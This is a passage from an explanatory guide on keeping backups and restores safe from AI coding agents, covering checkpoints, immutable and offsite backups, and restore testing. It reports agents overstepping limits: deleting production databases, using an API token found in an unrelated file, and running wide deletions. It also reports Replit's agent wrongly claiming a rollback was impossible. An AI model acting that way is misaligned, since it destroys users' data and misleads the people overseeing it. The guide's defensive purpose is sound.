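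Cline would recover much more, because its last snapshot before the reset should contain all five files as they stood after the previous tool use. If the developer had typed the hour of edits to `prices.py` since then, those edits would be missing. It would also be worth testing beforehand whether the snapshots include the settings file. Cline's *Checkpoints* describes them as covering everything, but a shadow repository is still Git, which skips ignored files unless the tool overrides that behavior.

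According to the same guide, checkpoints make it practical to let Cline act without approval for each step, because the cost of a mistake "drops to nearly zero". That is fair for a bad edit to a source file, but a checkpoint can't restore a dropped production table.

Hermes saves files just before a command that could damage them, instead of after the previous step. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* lists `git reset`, `git clean`, `rm`, `mv` and `dd` among the commands that trigger a checkpoint. With the feature turned on, Hermes would save the folder just before the reset, including the latest edits to `prices.py`. But if the agent had already changed a file in the folder during the same turn, the only checkpoint would date from before that change, and restoring it would lose the agent's later work. In either tool, the developer would still need the reflog to move the branch back,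 because a shadow repository restores files without changing the project's own Git history.

A list of dangerous commands can't cover everything. In the 48,218-file report, a script the agent had written deleted files, and the Hermes list doesn't include commands that simply run a script. Hermes also skips folders with more than 50,000 files, a limit that project was close to. If a snapshot fails, the agent's command still runs, and if Git isn't installed, Hermes turns checkpoints off without telling the user. It takes no checkpoints of files inside a container. Anyone who relies on checkpoints should confirm that one exists before giving the agent a risky task.

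Before restoring, Hermes saves the current state so that the user can undo the rollback. By default, it then restores only files whose contents still match what the agent last wrote, which protects any that a person has edited since. That default is a poor fit for the reset and clean, because the agent never wrote the lost versions with its editing tools. The developer would probably need the `--all` option, which restores every file in the checkpoint and overwrites later hand edits. Cline lets the user restore the files, the conversation or both. Gemini CLI's *Checkpointing* describes a restore in Google's command-line agent that also offers the original tool call again, so a hurried user could approve the same mistake twice.

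Hermes and Gemini CLI keep their checkpoints on the user's computer, and the Hermes store is in the user's home folder. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's explanation of how Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. The `rm -rf` command was meant to remove three project folders, but it ended in `~/`, which stands for the entire home folder. On a computer running Hermes, the same command would have deleted the checkpoints along with the projects.

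## When is a backup beyond the agent's own permissions?

A backup is beyond an agent's permissions if no user account, role or key the agent can use is able to delete it, alter it or make it unreadable. That includes credentials nobody meant to give the agent, such as a key it finds in a file. Before deleting anything, a cloud service checks which account, role or key sent the request. An agent using one with permission to delete backups can therefore remove them from a cloud account as easily as it can remove checkpoints from a home folder, even if the provider keeps the backups on different machines from the live data.

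In each of two accidents in early 2026, an agent deleted a production database and the owner could find no recent backup. Both times, the hosting company later recovered the data from a copy the owner couldn't see.

### DataTalks.Club

DataTalks.Club runs online courses, and its course platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. The database ran on Amazon's cloud platform, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Alexey Grigorev, who manages the course platform, described the accident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written under the name alexeyondata.

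Grigorev used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written definition. It records the resources it manages in a state file. In February 2026 he wanted to add a second website to the same setup, which would save him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude Code advised him to keep the two sites separate, but he overruled it.

1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the whole platform as missing and began to create a duplicate. He stopped it when he saw the long list of new resources.
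2. He asked Claude Code to find and delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder, including its state file, to the new computer.
3. The agent unpacked that folder, and the old state file replaced the new one. Grigorev didn't notice.
4. The agent proposed running `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file, as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. Grigorev let it go ahead. The state file now listed the production platform, so the command deleted the database, the network and the servers.

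AWS had been taking an automatic snapshot every night at 2:00. When Grigorev looked for one at about 23:00, he found none in the AWS console. An event log had an entry for the creation of that morning's snapshot, but clicking on it opened nothing. AWS support later told him that the deletion request had covered the snapshots as well as the database.

Support also found a snapshot that didn't appear in Grigorev's console. By then he had paid for a faster support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, and he spent most of an hour on the phone while AWS staff tried to recover the snapshot. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion, and one table contained 1,943,200 rows. If it was that morning's snapshot, it was missing about the last 21 hours of data before the deletion.

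AWS keeps database backups in S3, its file-storage service, separate from the database's own disk, so the snapshots Grigorev lost would probably have survived a disk failure. But when a customer deletes a database without choosing to retain its automated backups, AWS deletes those too. The hidden snapshot was beyond both the agent's permissions and Grigorev's, but he could hardly have planned to rely on it because he didn't know it existed.

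### PocketOS

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. Its founder, Crane, gives his account of the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the system. It encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

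To do that, the agent needed an API token, a key that lets software send commands to Railway. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Someone at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for deletions too. One request, which took nine seconds, deleted the production volume. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

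According to Crane, Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so deleting the volume deleted them too. The newest copy he could recover was three months old. He restored it and spent the Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings while customers were arriving to collect cars. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything newer.

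Railway gave a different explanation in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The request had triggered a cascading delete, which removes an item and everything attached to it, and this made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. Railway also keeps offsite "disaster backups" of customers' data, even if they haven't set up backups, in case of events such as a hardware failure or a natural disaster. Railway recovered the database. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's 27 April confirmation and describes the restoration as apparently complete.

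The two accounts disagree about whether the dashboard backups were destroyed or only hidden. Either way, Crane couldn't use them on the Saturday. Public records of the incident also differ on the recovery. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Railway API mentions it, while an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports the loss of all backups and omits it. Anyone who counts failed backups from such records should check what happened in the following days.

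Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had less luck with the same API command. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), antjanlaban describes deleting the wrong one of two volumes and asks for any snapshot Railway might have. An employee replied that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. The employee didn't mention offsite copies. A copy that only the provider can reach is well protected from an agent, but the provider decides whether to restore from it.

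### A dropped schema

Soon after Railway published its explanation, a children's science education business in Atlantic Canada asked for the same help. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad reports that the company lost its bookings, customer records and financial data. The command in the title deletes a named group of tables and everything that depends on them. The post doesn't mention an agent, but an agent with the database password could run the same command.

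Twenty minutes after the loss, the customer asked Railway to check its disaster backups, as it had for PocketOS. The reply marked as the solution on Railway's forum rejected the request. PocketOS had lost a volume, and Railway keeps safeguards for infrastructure events like that. This customer's volume was intact, and the database had correctly carried out a valid command. Railway could not roll back individual queries, so without its own backups, the customer had nothing to restore. When the thread closed, the customer was trying to reconstruct the data from the database's write-ahead log.

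This customer could have recovered from an ordinary volume backup, set up in the dashboard, because a SQL command inside the database can't touch it. Crane lost access to that kind of backup when an agent deleted the volume. PocketOS recovered from the offsite copy, which wasn't available to the science business. Whether a backup is independent therefore depends on which command does the damage and which identity sends it.

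### Five shared causes of failure

A shared cause is anything that can take away the live data and the backup together. Five of them matter for agents.

The first is a credential that can delete both. Crane complains that every Railway token is effectively an administrator's key. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the steps for creating a token made the broadest kind the easiest to choose. The two statements are compatible because the narrower tokens limit where a token works, whereas Crane also wanted limits on what it can do. A staging-only token would presumably have stopped the deletion in April, but a production token made for managing domains might still have allowed it.

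A restored database can expose the backup it came from. Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery* describes a feature that would have suited the dropped schema, since it sends the database's log to a separate storage bucket and restores into a new database without touching the old one. But the bucket has a single credential, which can both read and write. The restored database carries that credential in its settings, so anyone who can see those settings can also write to the original archive. If staff ask an agent to search the restored copy for missing rows, they may be giving it access to the archive as well.

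In a deletion cascade, by contrast, the agent deletes the parent resource and the provider's software removes whatever is attached, so the agent never has to mention the backups. Defaults matter a lot here. Broadcom's *Deleting RDS DB Instance fails with "NoDeleteAutomatedBackups must be specified"* describes a service for setting up AWS databases that deletes automated backups with the database unless the customer has chosen otherwise. On AWS, manual snapshots survive the deletion of the database, as does a final snapshot if someone requests one. Retained automated backups also survive, but only for the retention period that applied when the database was deleted, according to AWS's *Retaining automated backups*.

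An agent may still be able to use its credentials to delete a backup that was kept when its database was deleted. According to AWS's *Deleting retained automated backups*, a person deleting a retained backup in the console must first type "delete me". The equivalent command instead takes an identifier for the database, which an agent can look up.

An infrastructure definition can connect resources that the provider treats as separate. Suppose the retailer's Terraform files define both its database and a bucket of nightly exports. AWS doesn't link the two, but `terraform destroy` applies to both. An agent asked to reduce the cloud bill could also do damage with a small edit, such as shortening backup retention from 30 days to one, and nobody would notice until they needed an older copy.

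After his accident, Grigorev created backups that Terraform doesn't manage. He also turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, so that attempts to delete the database fail. He notes that anyone with command-line access can still switch this protection off. It would stop a careless `destroy` command, but an agent that reads the resulting error message might well disable the setting and try again.

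An entire account, or the provider behind it, can fail. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) reports that Google Cloud accidentally deleted the subscription of UniSuper, a pension fund with 615,000 members. The deletion also removed UniSuper's replica in a second region. The article credits the fund's recovery to a backup at another provider. Members still couldn't use their online accounts for about two weeks.

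Sometimes the data survive but nobody can reach them. In May 2026, Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway's account, according to *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026). Google restored access within minutes, but the disks took about an hour and a half to come back, and the whole outage lasted about eight hours. Customers' programs on Railway's own hardware and on AWS also became unreachable, because Railway's traffic routing depended on a service hosted at Google. No agent caused this outage, but an agent with the account owner's login could close an account, and a backup stored in that account would be no help.

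The last shared cause is a retention period that ends before anyone notices the damage. In *Project deletion recovery / data restoration request*, shkumbin asks Railway for a database from a project that had disappeared about two and a half months earlier, possibly through accidental deletion. A project deletion could be undone only within two days. Railway refused repeatedly, saying it keeps its internal copies for catastrophes on its own side.

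According to Railway's *Backups*, backups that customers schedule themselves are kept for 6 days if daily, 27 days if weekly and 89 days if monthly. The miscategorized transactions in Neon's guide went unnoticed for 10 days. If that happened on Railway, every daily backup would contain the error by then, and the newest clean copy would be a weekly one made up to seven days before the agent's mistake. Railway's point-in-time archive goes back roughly four weeks for PostgreSQL but only 7 days for MySQL, so a MySQL customer who relied on it alone would have no clean copy left.

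### Separate accounts and pulled backups

Keeping backups in a second cloud account with its own login addresses several of these problems. A token for the production account doesn't work there, cascading deletions in production don't reach it, and the production Terraform files don't need to include it. Grigorev was considering separate accounts for his next project, to keep development away from production.

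Production can push backups to the second account, or the second account can pull them from production. If production pushes them, it needs a key to the backup account. An agent that finds this key can do whatever the key permits, which may include overwriting old copies. If the backup account pulls them, a scheduled job in that account logs in to production with a read-only identity and fetches the data, so production holds no key to the backups.

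Where a company keeps its keys also matters. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes a break-in at Railway in October 2026. The attacker decrypted some customers' stored variables in up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Developers commonly keep passwords and keys in these variables. A customer who had stored the key to an outside backup in them could have lost control of both copies to one intruder. With pulled backups, there would have been no such key to steal.

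The administrator of a separate backup account can still delete the copies, and so can an agent on a laptop where that administrator is logged in. Many companies also manage all their accounts from one central account, whose owner may be able to change permissions in the others. The job that pulls data into the backup account is a confidentiality risk, because its identity can read every customer record. It also copies any data an agent has already scrambled, so the backup account needs to keep old copies long enough for someone to notice the damage.

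### Object lock

An immutable backup is one that some or all users cannot alter or delete before a set date. AWS offers this feature for its file storage as Object Lock, which has two levels of strictness.

In governance mode, the weaker of the two modes, AWS blocks deletion for most users but lets an administrator exempt some of them. VAST Data, a storage company whose product offers the same modes, explains that an exempt user must also add a specific line to the request to bypass the lock. An ordinary delete command from an exempt agent will therefore fail. This protects well against accidental deletion, but a persistent agent can look up the missing line in the documentation.

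In compliance mode, nobody can delete the locked copy or shorten its retention period. AWS says this applies even to the root user, the login that comes with the account and normally has full access to it. According to KodeKloud's training notes, *Amazon Simple Storage Service (Amazon S3)*, the remaining way around the lock is to delete the entire AWS account.

If someone locks a large backup in compliance mode for ten years by mistake, the company must pay to store it for the full ten years or close the account. A backup containing data that a customer wants erased must also stay until its retention period ends. AWS suggests testing retention periods in governance mode before committing to compliance mode.

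A lock protects only the copies that already exist. An agent could still stop the nightly backup job, and the locked backups would grow older until the last one expired. If the company encrypts its backups, an agent could also make the locked copies useless by destroying the key, so the key needs at least as much protection as the data.

Much of the demand for immutable backups comes from ransomware. Attackers often go after the backups first, since a victim who can restore its data has less reason to pay. An agent trying to fix a staging problem has no such motive, so the rate at which criminals destroy backups is a poor estimate of how often agents will. But Grigorev's agent and Crane's both destroyed backups without looking for them. Governance mode may be enough to protect against such accidents if the agent's identity has no exemption. Compliance mode is safer where the agent runs with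 an administrator's login.

### Soft delete

Soft delete keeps deleted data recoverable for a set time, without a second account or a backup job. Railway already had a 48-hour grace period for deleted projects and volumes, which Abdelwahab had described in an earlier post, but API requests skipped it, and the agent in the PocketOS accident used the API. After the accident, Railway extended the delay to API requests and delayed the deletion of a volume's backups.

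Users have since described how this works in practice. In the thread *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a customer tries to recover data from a deleted volume by reattaching it to a service. Railway's support bot explains that the volume is frozen during the 48 hours and that the way to restore it is through a link Railway emails to the workspace's administrators. In a second thread, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a user complains that the command line reported a successful deletion but the volume was still listed. The waiting period had only begun.

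A 48-hour window is short for a small company. The agent deleted PocketOS's volume on a Friday afternoon, and Crane reacted within ten minutes. If the staff had gone home without reading the email, the window would have closed on Sunday afternoon, before they returned to work. Other products use very different periods. NetApp, which makes storage systems, keeps a deleted volume for at least 12 hours by default. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a 30-day trash folder in a service for building image-recognition models.

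Roboflow's users can also empty the trash immediately. An agent whose identity has that permission can bypass the 30-day grace period, and might do so if told to "free up some space". Soft delete also doesn't protect against a command that changes data without deleting the container that holds it. The science business's volume was never deleted, so no grace period began.

A delay can work well when it is outside the agent's reach, as one law professor's recovery of his lecture notes shows. In November 2026, William Baude of the University of Chicago asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old notes and went to lunch. PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) quotes the message he found when he returned. Claude had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes, and reported that it was impossible to restore them. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI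 tasked with renumbering pages* reports that he later recovered the files through Dropbox, which syncs folders between computers and its own servers.

Dropbox keeps deleted files for a limited time, which probably saved the notes. Claude had presumably not looked among those deleted files. Synchronization alone would not have helped, because it copies deletions too, as a database replica does. If the agent had also controlled a browser where Baude was logged in to Dropbox, it might have been able to restore the files or delete them permanently.

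### Offline copies

An offline copy is stored on a tape or disk that isn't connected to any computer, so no credentials an agent finds will let it delete the copy. The copy also survives if a cloud account is closed or a provider fails.

An offline backup can still be lost to theft, fire or reuse of the wrong tape. An agent can also reach it while the disk is plugged in for an update. An external drive that stays connected to a laptop appears as another folder, so a command that deletes everything under a given path may delete the backup too. Alternating between two drives, with one always unplugged, avoids most of this risk.

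The main drawback of an offline copy is that it goes out of date. If the retailer's owner takes a disk home every Friday, a deletion on Thursday loses almost a week of orders. Offline copies suit material that no longer changes. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* is about an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season. A finished season is large but doesn't change, so a copy on a disconnected disk would have stayed current.

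### Testing with a sacrificial restore point

Permission settings are easy to misread. PocketOS thought it had a token for managing domains, and Grigorev thought he had daily backups. Trying to delete a backup with the agent's permissions is a more reliable check, provided that the backup contains only worthless data and has the same location and settings as the real ones.

1. List every identity the agent can reach. This includes the credentials someone gave it and those it could find in configuration files, scripts, environment variables and logged-in browser sessions. If one identity can create tokens or switch to another role, add those to the list.
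2. Create a small test database with junk data, and let the normal backup system make a restore point from it.
3. With each identity in turn, try to delete the restore point. Then try to shorten its retention period and remove any lock.
4. With each identity that is able to, delete the test database itself, to see whether a cascade removes the backup. Make a fresh restore point after every successful deletion.
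5. Log in with an identity that isn't on the list, and check that the surviving copies are still there and still load. A full restore drill needs more than this.

KodeKloud's notes describe an AWS demonstration in which a user has full access to file storage but lacks the exemption from governance mode. When that user tries to delete a locked file, AWS blocks the deletion.

A refused delete proves little if the token had expired or the command contained a typo, so the tester should confirm that the same identity can still perform an action it is allowed to perform. A delete that appears to succeed can also mislead, because storage with Object Lock keeps old versions of each file and an ordinary delete command only hides the latest one. The test therefore has to specify the exact version to delete. In compliance mode, nobody can delete the junk file until its retention period ends, so the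 test should use a short period, and a day is long enough.

The hypothetical retailer might get these results:

| Identity the agent can reach | Nightly snapshot in the production account | Pulled copy in a second account |
|---|---|---|
| Database password | Refused | Refused |
| Deployment token found in a script | Refused when named directly; deleted along with the test database | Refused |
| Owner's login, saved in the laptop's browser | Deleted | Deleted, because the same login opens both accounts |

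The nightly snapshot is independent of an agent that has only the database password, so it protects against the dropped customer table. It does not protect against an agent that finds the deployment token. A permissions review could easily miss the second row, because the token can be used to remove a snapshot even though it has no permission to delete snapshots. The access in the third row removes the benefit of the second account. The owner could fix this with a separate login that is never used on the laptop, or with a compliance-mode lock on the pulled copies, and then repeat the test for that row. Any computer in use collects new tokens and saved passwords, so the list of identities from last spring will probably be incomplete by autumn.

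## How can anyone know that a restore will work?

A copy that no agent can delete may still be useless, and staff often discover this only when they try to load it. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter from the company's guide to running large services, compares a broken backup to a dead light bulb, which may have failed days before someone flicks the switch and notices. The chapter's main lesson is that people can know their data is recoverable only by actually recovering it.

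### Seven kinds of evidence

Most firms have some evidence that their backups work, though it may be only a message that last night's job succeeded. The table lists evidence the retailer could collect about its nightly backup, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it catches | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The backup job reported success | A full disk, a wrong password or a crash during the job | The job copied the wrong database or wrote nothing |
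| A file exists, with a recent date and a plausible size | An empty folder, or a job that stopped weeks ago | The file's contents are damaged |
| Checksums match | Damage in storage or during copying | The file is a perfect copy of an incomplete export |
| The database starts from the copy | A lost encryption key, missing log files or an incompatible version | Tables are missing, empty or out of date |
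| Known queries agree | Missing rows, old data or altered values in the tables that the queries read | Code, settings or product images are missing |
| The application runs | A missing payment key, or code that expects a column the old database lacks | The restore takes two days, or only one employee knows how to do it |
| The whole service returns within its target time | Slow disks, missing passwords or steps in the wrong order | The real accident differs from the rehearsed one |

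A success message is weak evidence partly because a job that never starts can't report a failure. Google recommends an alert that fires when the expected success signal doesn't arrive.

PostgreSQL's `pg_verifybackup` tool checks a backup against a manifest, a list of its files that the database writes when it makes the backup. According to the manual, the tool can't make every check that a running server would, so users should also perform test restores. One example in the manual stores the manifest in a secure location away from the backup. This is sensible where agents are involved, because an agent that could rewrite both might leave a damaged backup that still matches its manifest.

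A test copy of the retailer's shop running on restored data might email real customers or charge their cards, so it should run without the live email and payment keys. The copy also contains every customer record, so staff need to protect it as carefully as the original.

Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from data loss* recommends judging a test by data integrity, the recovery time objective and the recovery point objective. If the retailer's targets are at most 24 hours of lost data and four hours of downtime, a drill that recovers every row but takes nine hours fails because it misses the recovery time objective.

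### GitLab's outage in 2017

In January 2017, GitLab, which hosts Git repositories and tools for managing software projects, had several ways to recover its main database. Almost all of them failed on the same night, during an outage that did not involve an AI agent. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains how they failed.

On the evening of 31 January, heavy load broke replication between the main database server and its standby. To restart replication, engineers had to empty the standby's data folder and copy the database to it again. At about 23:30 UTC, one of them emptied the folder on the main server by mistake. The engineer stopped the command within a second or two, but it had already removed about 300 GB. The team couldn't recover the data from the standby because they had already emptied it.

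The engineers then looked for the daily exports that a scheduled job was supposed to upload to an AWS storage bucket, but the bucket was empty. The job used version 9.2 of PostgreSQL's export program, while the database ran version 9.6, and the mismatch made the program stop with an error. The job sent emails about its errors, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked the required authentication.

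GitLab also used disk snapshots on Microsoft's Azure cloud, but it had never turned them on for the database servers because it assumed the other methods were enough. The only remaining option was the snapshots GitLab used to fill its staging environment. The scheduled one was almost 24 hours old, but by luck an engineer had taken another at about 17:20 for an unrelated experiment, and GitLab restored from that.

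The copy was on cheap disks limited to about 60 megabits per second, so moving it to production took around 18 hours. GitLab permanently lost about six hours of database changes, including at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and roughly 700 new user accounts. The Git repositories survived because GitLab stored them separately.

Opening the storage bucket once after the exports began failing would have revealed the problem. The slow disks were harder to spot because the staging copies worked well for their normal purpose, but a timed drill would have exposed them. According to the postmortem, nobody tested the backups regularly because nobody was responsible for doing so. GitLab moved to hourly snapshots and planned to automate restore tests and assign an owner for data durability.

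### Grigorev's nightly restore test

Alexey Grigorev admitted, after an agent's Terraform command had deleted his course platform's database, that he had never fully tested his restore path. Writing as alexeyondata, he describes the automatic test he then built:

1. At 2:00, AWS makes its usual automated backup.
2. At about 3:00, a scheduled program creates a new database from that backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes.
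3. A second program runs `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM email`, which counts the rows in a table called `email`.
4. If the check passes, the system stops the new database, so that Grigorev pays only for its storage. It then deletes the copy from the night before.

Restoring the backup every night is much better than relying on a success message. It shows that AWS can turn the backup into a running database and measures how long that takes. It also leaves a recent copy ready to start if production fails.

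The single query proves little about the data, though. A count query runs without error on an empty table and returns zero, so the program needs to compare the result with an expected number. Even a correct count wouldn't reveal scrambled email addresses. The query also doesn't read the table of course answers, and the test doesn't start the website.

The test also covers only AWS's automated backup, so the separate copies that Grigorev made after the accident need their own restore test. The nightly cleanup adds a small risk because it needs permission to delete databases. If it were given the wrong database name, it could try to delete the production database, though his new deletion protection should block that.

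A few more queries would catch most of what the count misses. The retailer could use these:

- Count the rows in every table and compare the results with counts recorded when the backup ran.
- Check that the newest order dates from shortly before 02:00.
- Add up last month's orders and compare the total with the accounts.
- Look up a test customer whose name and address never change.
- List any orders whose customer doesn't exist.

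The monthly total is useful because last month's orders should no longer change, so even a small difference deserves an explanation. Google similarly verifies data in very large datasets once they have stopped changing and treats the verified portions as "trust points".

### The lost edit of The Challenge Sverige

In October 2026, an AI agent reportedly wiped the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality competition, five weeks before its premiere. According to *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company had given an AI agent access to the server, and that the agent had deleted many hundreds of days of work. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a "technical breakdown" at that point and said it didn't know about any AI involvement.

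Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that TV4 then investigated, found no AI involvement and attributed the loss to human error. Programme director Mia Lindqvist told Aftonbladet that a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the series again, but TV4 had to move the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

News coverage mixed the two versions. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) gives TV4's explanation under the headline and then tells the agent story as fact. TV4 was investigating a mishap in its own production, so some doubt about its explanation may remain, but the case shouldn't count as a confirmed example of damage by an agent.

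Whichever account is right, nobody could restore the edit, so it is still a good example of an untrustworthy backup. The reports don't explain how the backup failed. A realistic test for a project like this would be to open the backup on a different computer and play an episode from start to finish, because intact video files aren't enough if the editing project won't load.

### Replit and the rollback that worked

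An agent may also be wrong about whether data are recoverable. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was testing Replit's coding agent. He had told it to make no changes without permission, but it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, but he tried the rollback anyway. A news report in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes his post from 19 July: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work". He later told Fortune that, given what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's statement.

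Replit's own description of its rollback, quoted in The Stack, lists database changes among the things it reverses, which would have given him a reason to doubt the agent's statement. The statement would be closer to the truth today, because rolling back to a Replit checkpoint no longer changes the production database. An agent that learned about a product from old documentation could easily say that a rollback will restore data when it won't, or that it won't when it will.

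An agent's claim that data can or cannot be recovered should be tested. If an agent reports that data are gone for good, staff should look for a restore point before they rebuild anything, because rebuilding can overwrite what remains. A false claim that data can be recovered can do more harm, so if an agent says it has made a backup and is about to change the production database, someone should load that backup first. The agent can restore it, as long as a person or a separate program checks the result.

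### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose the retailer tests its restore procedure several times and it always works. The true failure rate could still be well above zero. If each restore fails with probability *p*, and the tests are independent, the chance that *N* tests all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*) ≈ 3/*N*

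The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 29 tests with no failures, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 9.8%. A procedure that failed 10% of the time would pass all 29 tests less than 5% of the time.

After one successful test restore, the upper bound on the failure rate is 95%, at 95% confidence. It falls to 22% after twelve tests without a failure, and below 1% after 299. Even so, the first test is probably the most useful, because it catches faults that would stop every restore, such as an empty bucket or a lost key.

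The calculation depends heavily on the tests being independent. Restoring the same file 29 times in one afternoon mostly repeats one test. Restoring 29 different backups is better, but those restores may all rely on the same script and the same employee's saved password. Tests also give little evidence about conditions that nobody has tried. If every test runs while the production account is working, the bound doesn't apply to a restore after an agent has closed that account.

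If one of the 29 tests fails, the upper bound rises to about 15%. Staff would normally fix the cause, though, and the old results would then come from a system that no longer exists. A new database version or storage provider also makes earlier tests less relevant.

### How often to test

Once the versions no longer matched, GitLab's exports would have failed every night until someone fixed the job, rather than at random. When backups break silently like this, the time since the last test matters more than the total number of tests.

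Suppose backups break silently at an average rate λ, and staff test them at regular intervals of length τ and immediately fix any fault they find. If λτ is small, the chance of a break in any one interval is about λτ. On average, a break happens halfway through the interval and lasts until the next test, so the backups are unusable for a fraction of about λτ/2 of the time.

With 0.5 breaks a year and monthly testing, if an agent drops the customer table on a random day, the retailer's chance of finding its backups broken is 0.5 × (1/12) / 2, or about 2%. The table shows the chance for other testing intervals at the same rate of breaks.

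| Time between tests | Share of time with broken backups |
|---|---:|
| One day | 0.07% |
| One week | 0.5% |
| One month | 2% |
| Three months | 6% |
| One year | 21% |

The short formula would give 25% for annual tests, but it overestimates when λτ is this large, so the table uses the exact value. Without tests, the chance that the backups have broken keeps growing and reaches 78% after three years.

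These figures assume that the test catches every kind of break. If a simple count query catches only half of them, the rest can build up undetected no matter how often the query runs. At 0.25 missed breaks a year, there is a 39% chance after two years that the backups have a fault the nightly test can't detect. A sensible schedule might combine a quick automatic test every night with a full rehearsal every few months.

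The rate is also hard to know. The 0.5 is only an illustration, and a firm would have to estimate its own rate from the breaks its tests uncover. One break in two years suggests 0.5 a year, but so little data is also compatible with a rate of almost three, which would raise the monthly figure to around 11%. Accidents may not happen on random days either, since an agent could delete something during the same hurried migration that breaks the backups.

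Drills also give people practice, a benefit that the formula leaves out. When Gmail lost a significant amount of user data in February 2011, Google had already simulated large restores from tape many times. It could tell people roughly how long the recovery would take, and it finished within several hours of that estimate.

### Finding the last clean state

A restore can run without errors and still bring back bad data. In a study of 19 data recovery efforts, Google found that the hardest cases involved low-level corruption or deletion discovered weeks or months after a software bug had reached production. An agent that gets a few records wrong each day could cause the same kind of damage.

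On 6 February 2012, Google Music began using a new version of its program for removing tracks that users had deleted. The program also wrongly removed about 600,000 references to audio files, affecting 21,000 users. Nobody noticed until 6 March, when a user reported skipped tracks.

Backup tapes held 436,223 of the tracks. The program had deleted the other 161,000 or so before Google could back them up. Most of these were store-bought or promotional tracks, which Google replaced from the store's own copies. It had users' devices upload the rest again. The tape recovery took longer than the two days planned, partly because a vendor left out 1,862 tapes and another 17 were faulty. Staff had practised with the recovery tool only weeks before.

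If the retailer discovers scrambled addresses and doesn't know when the damage started, it can find the last clean backup with a binary search. With 60 daily backups, staff restore one from the middle of the period and check the addresses. If they are clean, the damage started after that backup, and if not, it started before. Each check halves the number of candidates, so the search takes about six restores.

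This works only if the damage stays in place once it appears and staff have a reliable way to recognize it. If an agent has changed three addresses out of 20,000, checking ten at random will almost certainly miss them. A query for postcodes that don't match their towns would be more likely to find them.

Logs can be a quicker way to find the right restore point. A database log or the agent's session log may show the exact second of the first bad write, and staff can then restore to just before it. That write is much easier to find if the agent has its own database login, because changes it makes through the administrator's login look the same as the administrator's own.

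Often no single clean state is worth going back to. If an agent damages a few addresses every day for a month, the last clean backup is a month old, but most addresses were correct yesterday. Google notes that recovering from this kind of corruption means restoring different subsets of the data to different points in time.

Agents that keep a long-term memory have a similar problem with their own records. A wrong fact stored in January might affect decisions until someone spots it in June. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on such systems, found that only 27 of the 435 works it covered offered any way to roll back. It also points out that nobody can list the decisions that need repair unless the system records which stored facts each action relied on.

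Restoring is simpler when damage is detected early. Gmail runs programs called validators, mostly once a day, that check stored data for inconsistencies, and its developers expect to learn within 24 hours of bugs that cause them. After the Google Music loss, Google added alerts for unusually large deletions. It suggests triggering one when, for example, total deletions reach ten times the level they normally exceed only 5% of the time. A small shop could run a nightly query that warns its owner if more than 100 addresses have changed since the day before. If checks are too strict, staff get tired of false alarms and turn the checks off.

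### Full and selective restores

A full restore returns the whole database to an earlier state, while a selective restore brings back only the damaged parts.

Suppose an agent rewrites 400 customer addresses in a shop's database on 1 November and staff notice on 11 November. In between, the shop takes 900 orders, and 25 of the 400 customers enter a new address themselves. Restoring the backup from 31 October would fix the agent's errors but lose those orders and the customers' own changes.

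For a selective restore, staff first save the current database in case they make things worse. They load the old backup as a separate database, as Neon advises in its guide for agent developers, and compare three versions of each address.

| Backup, 31 October | Agent's version, 1 November | Live database, 11 November | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
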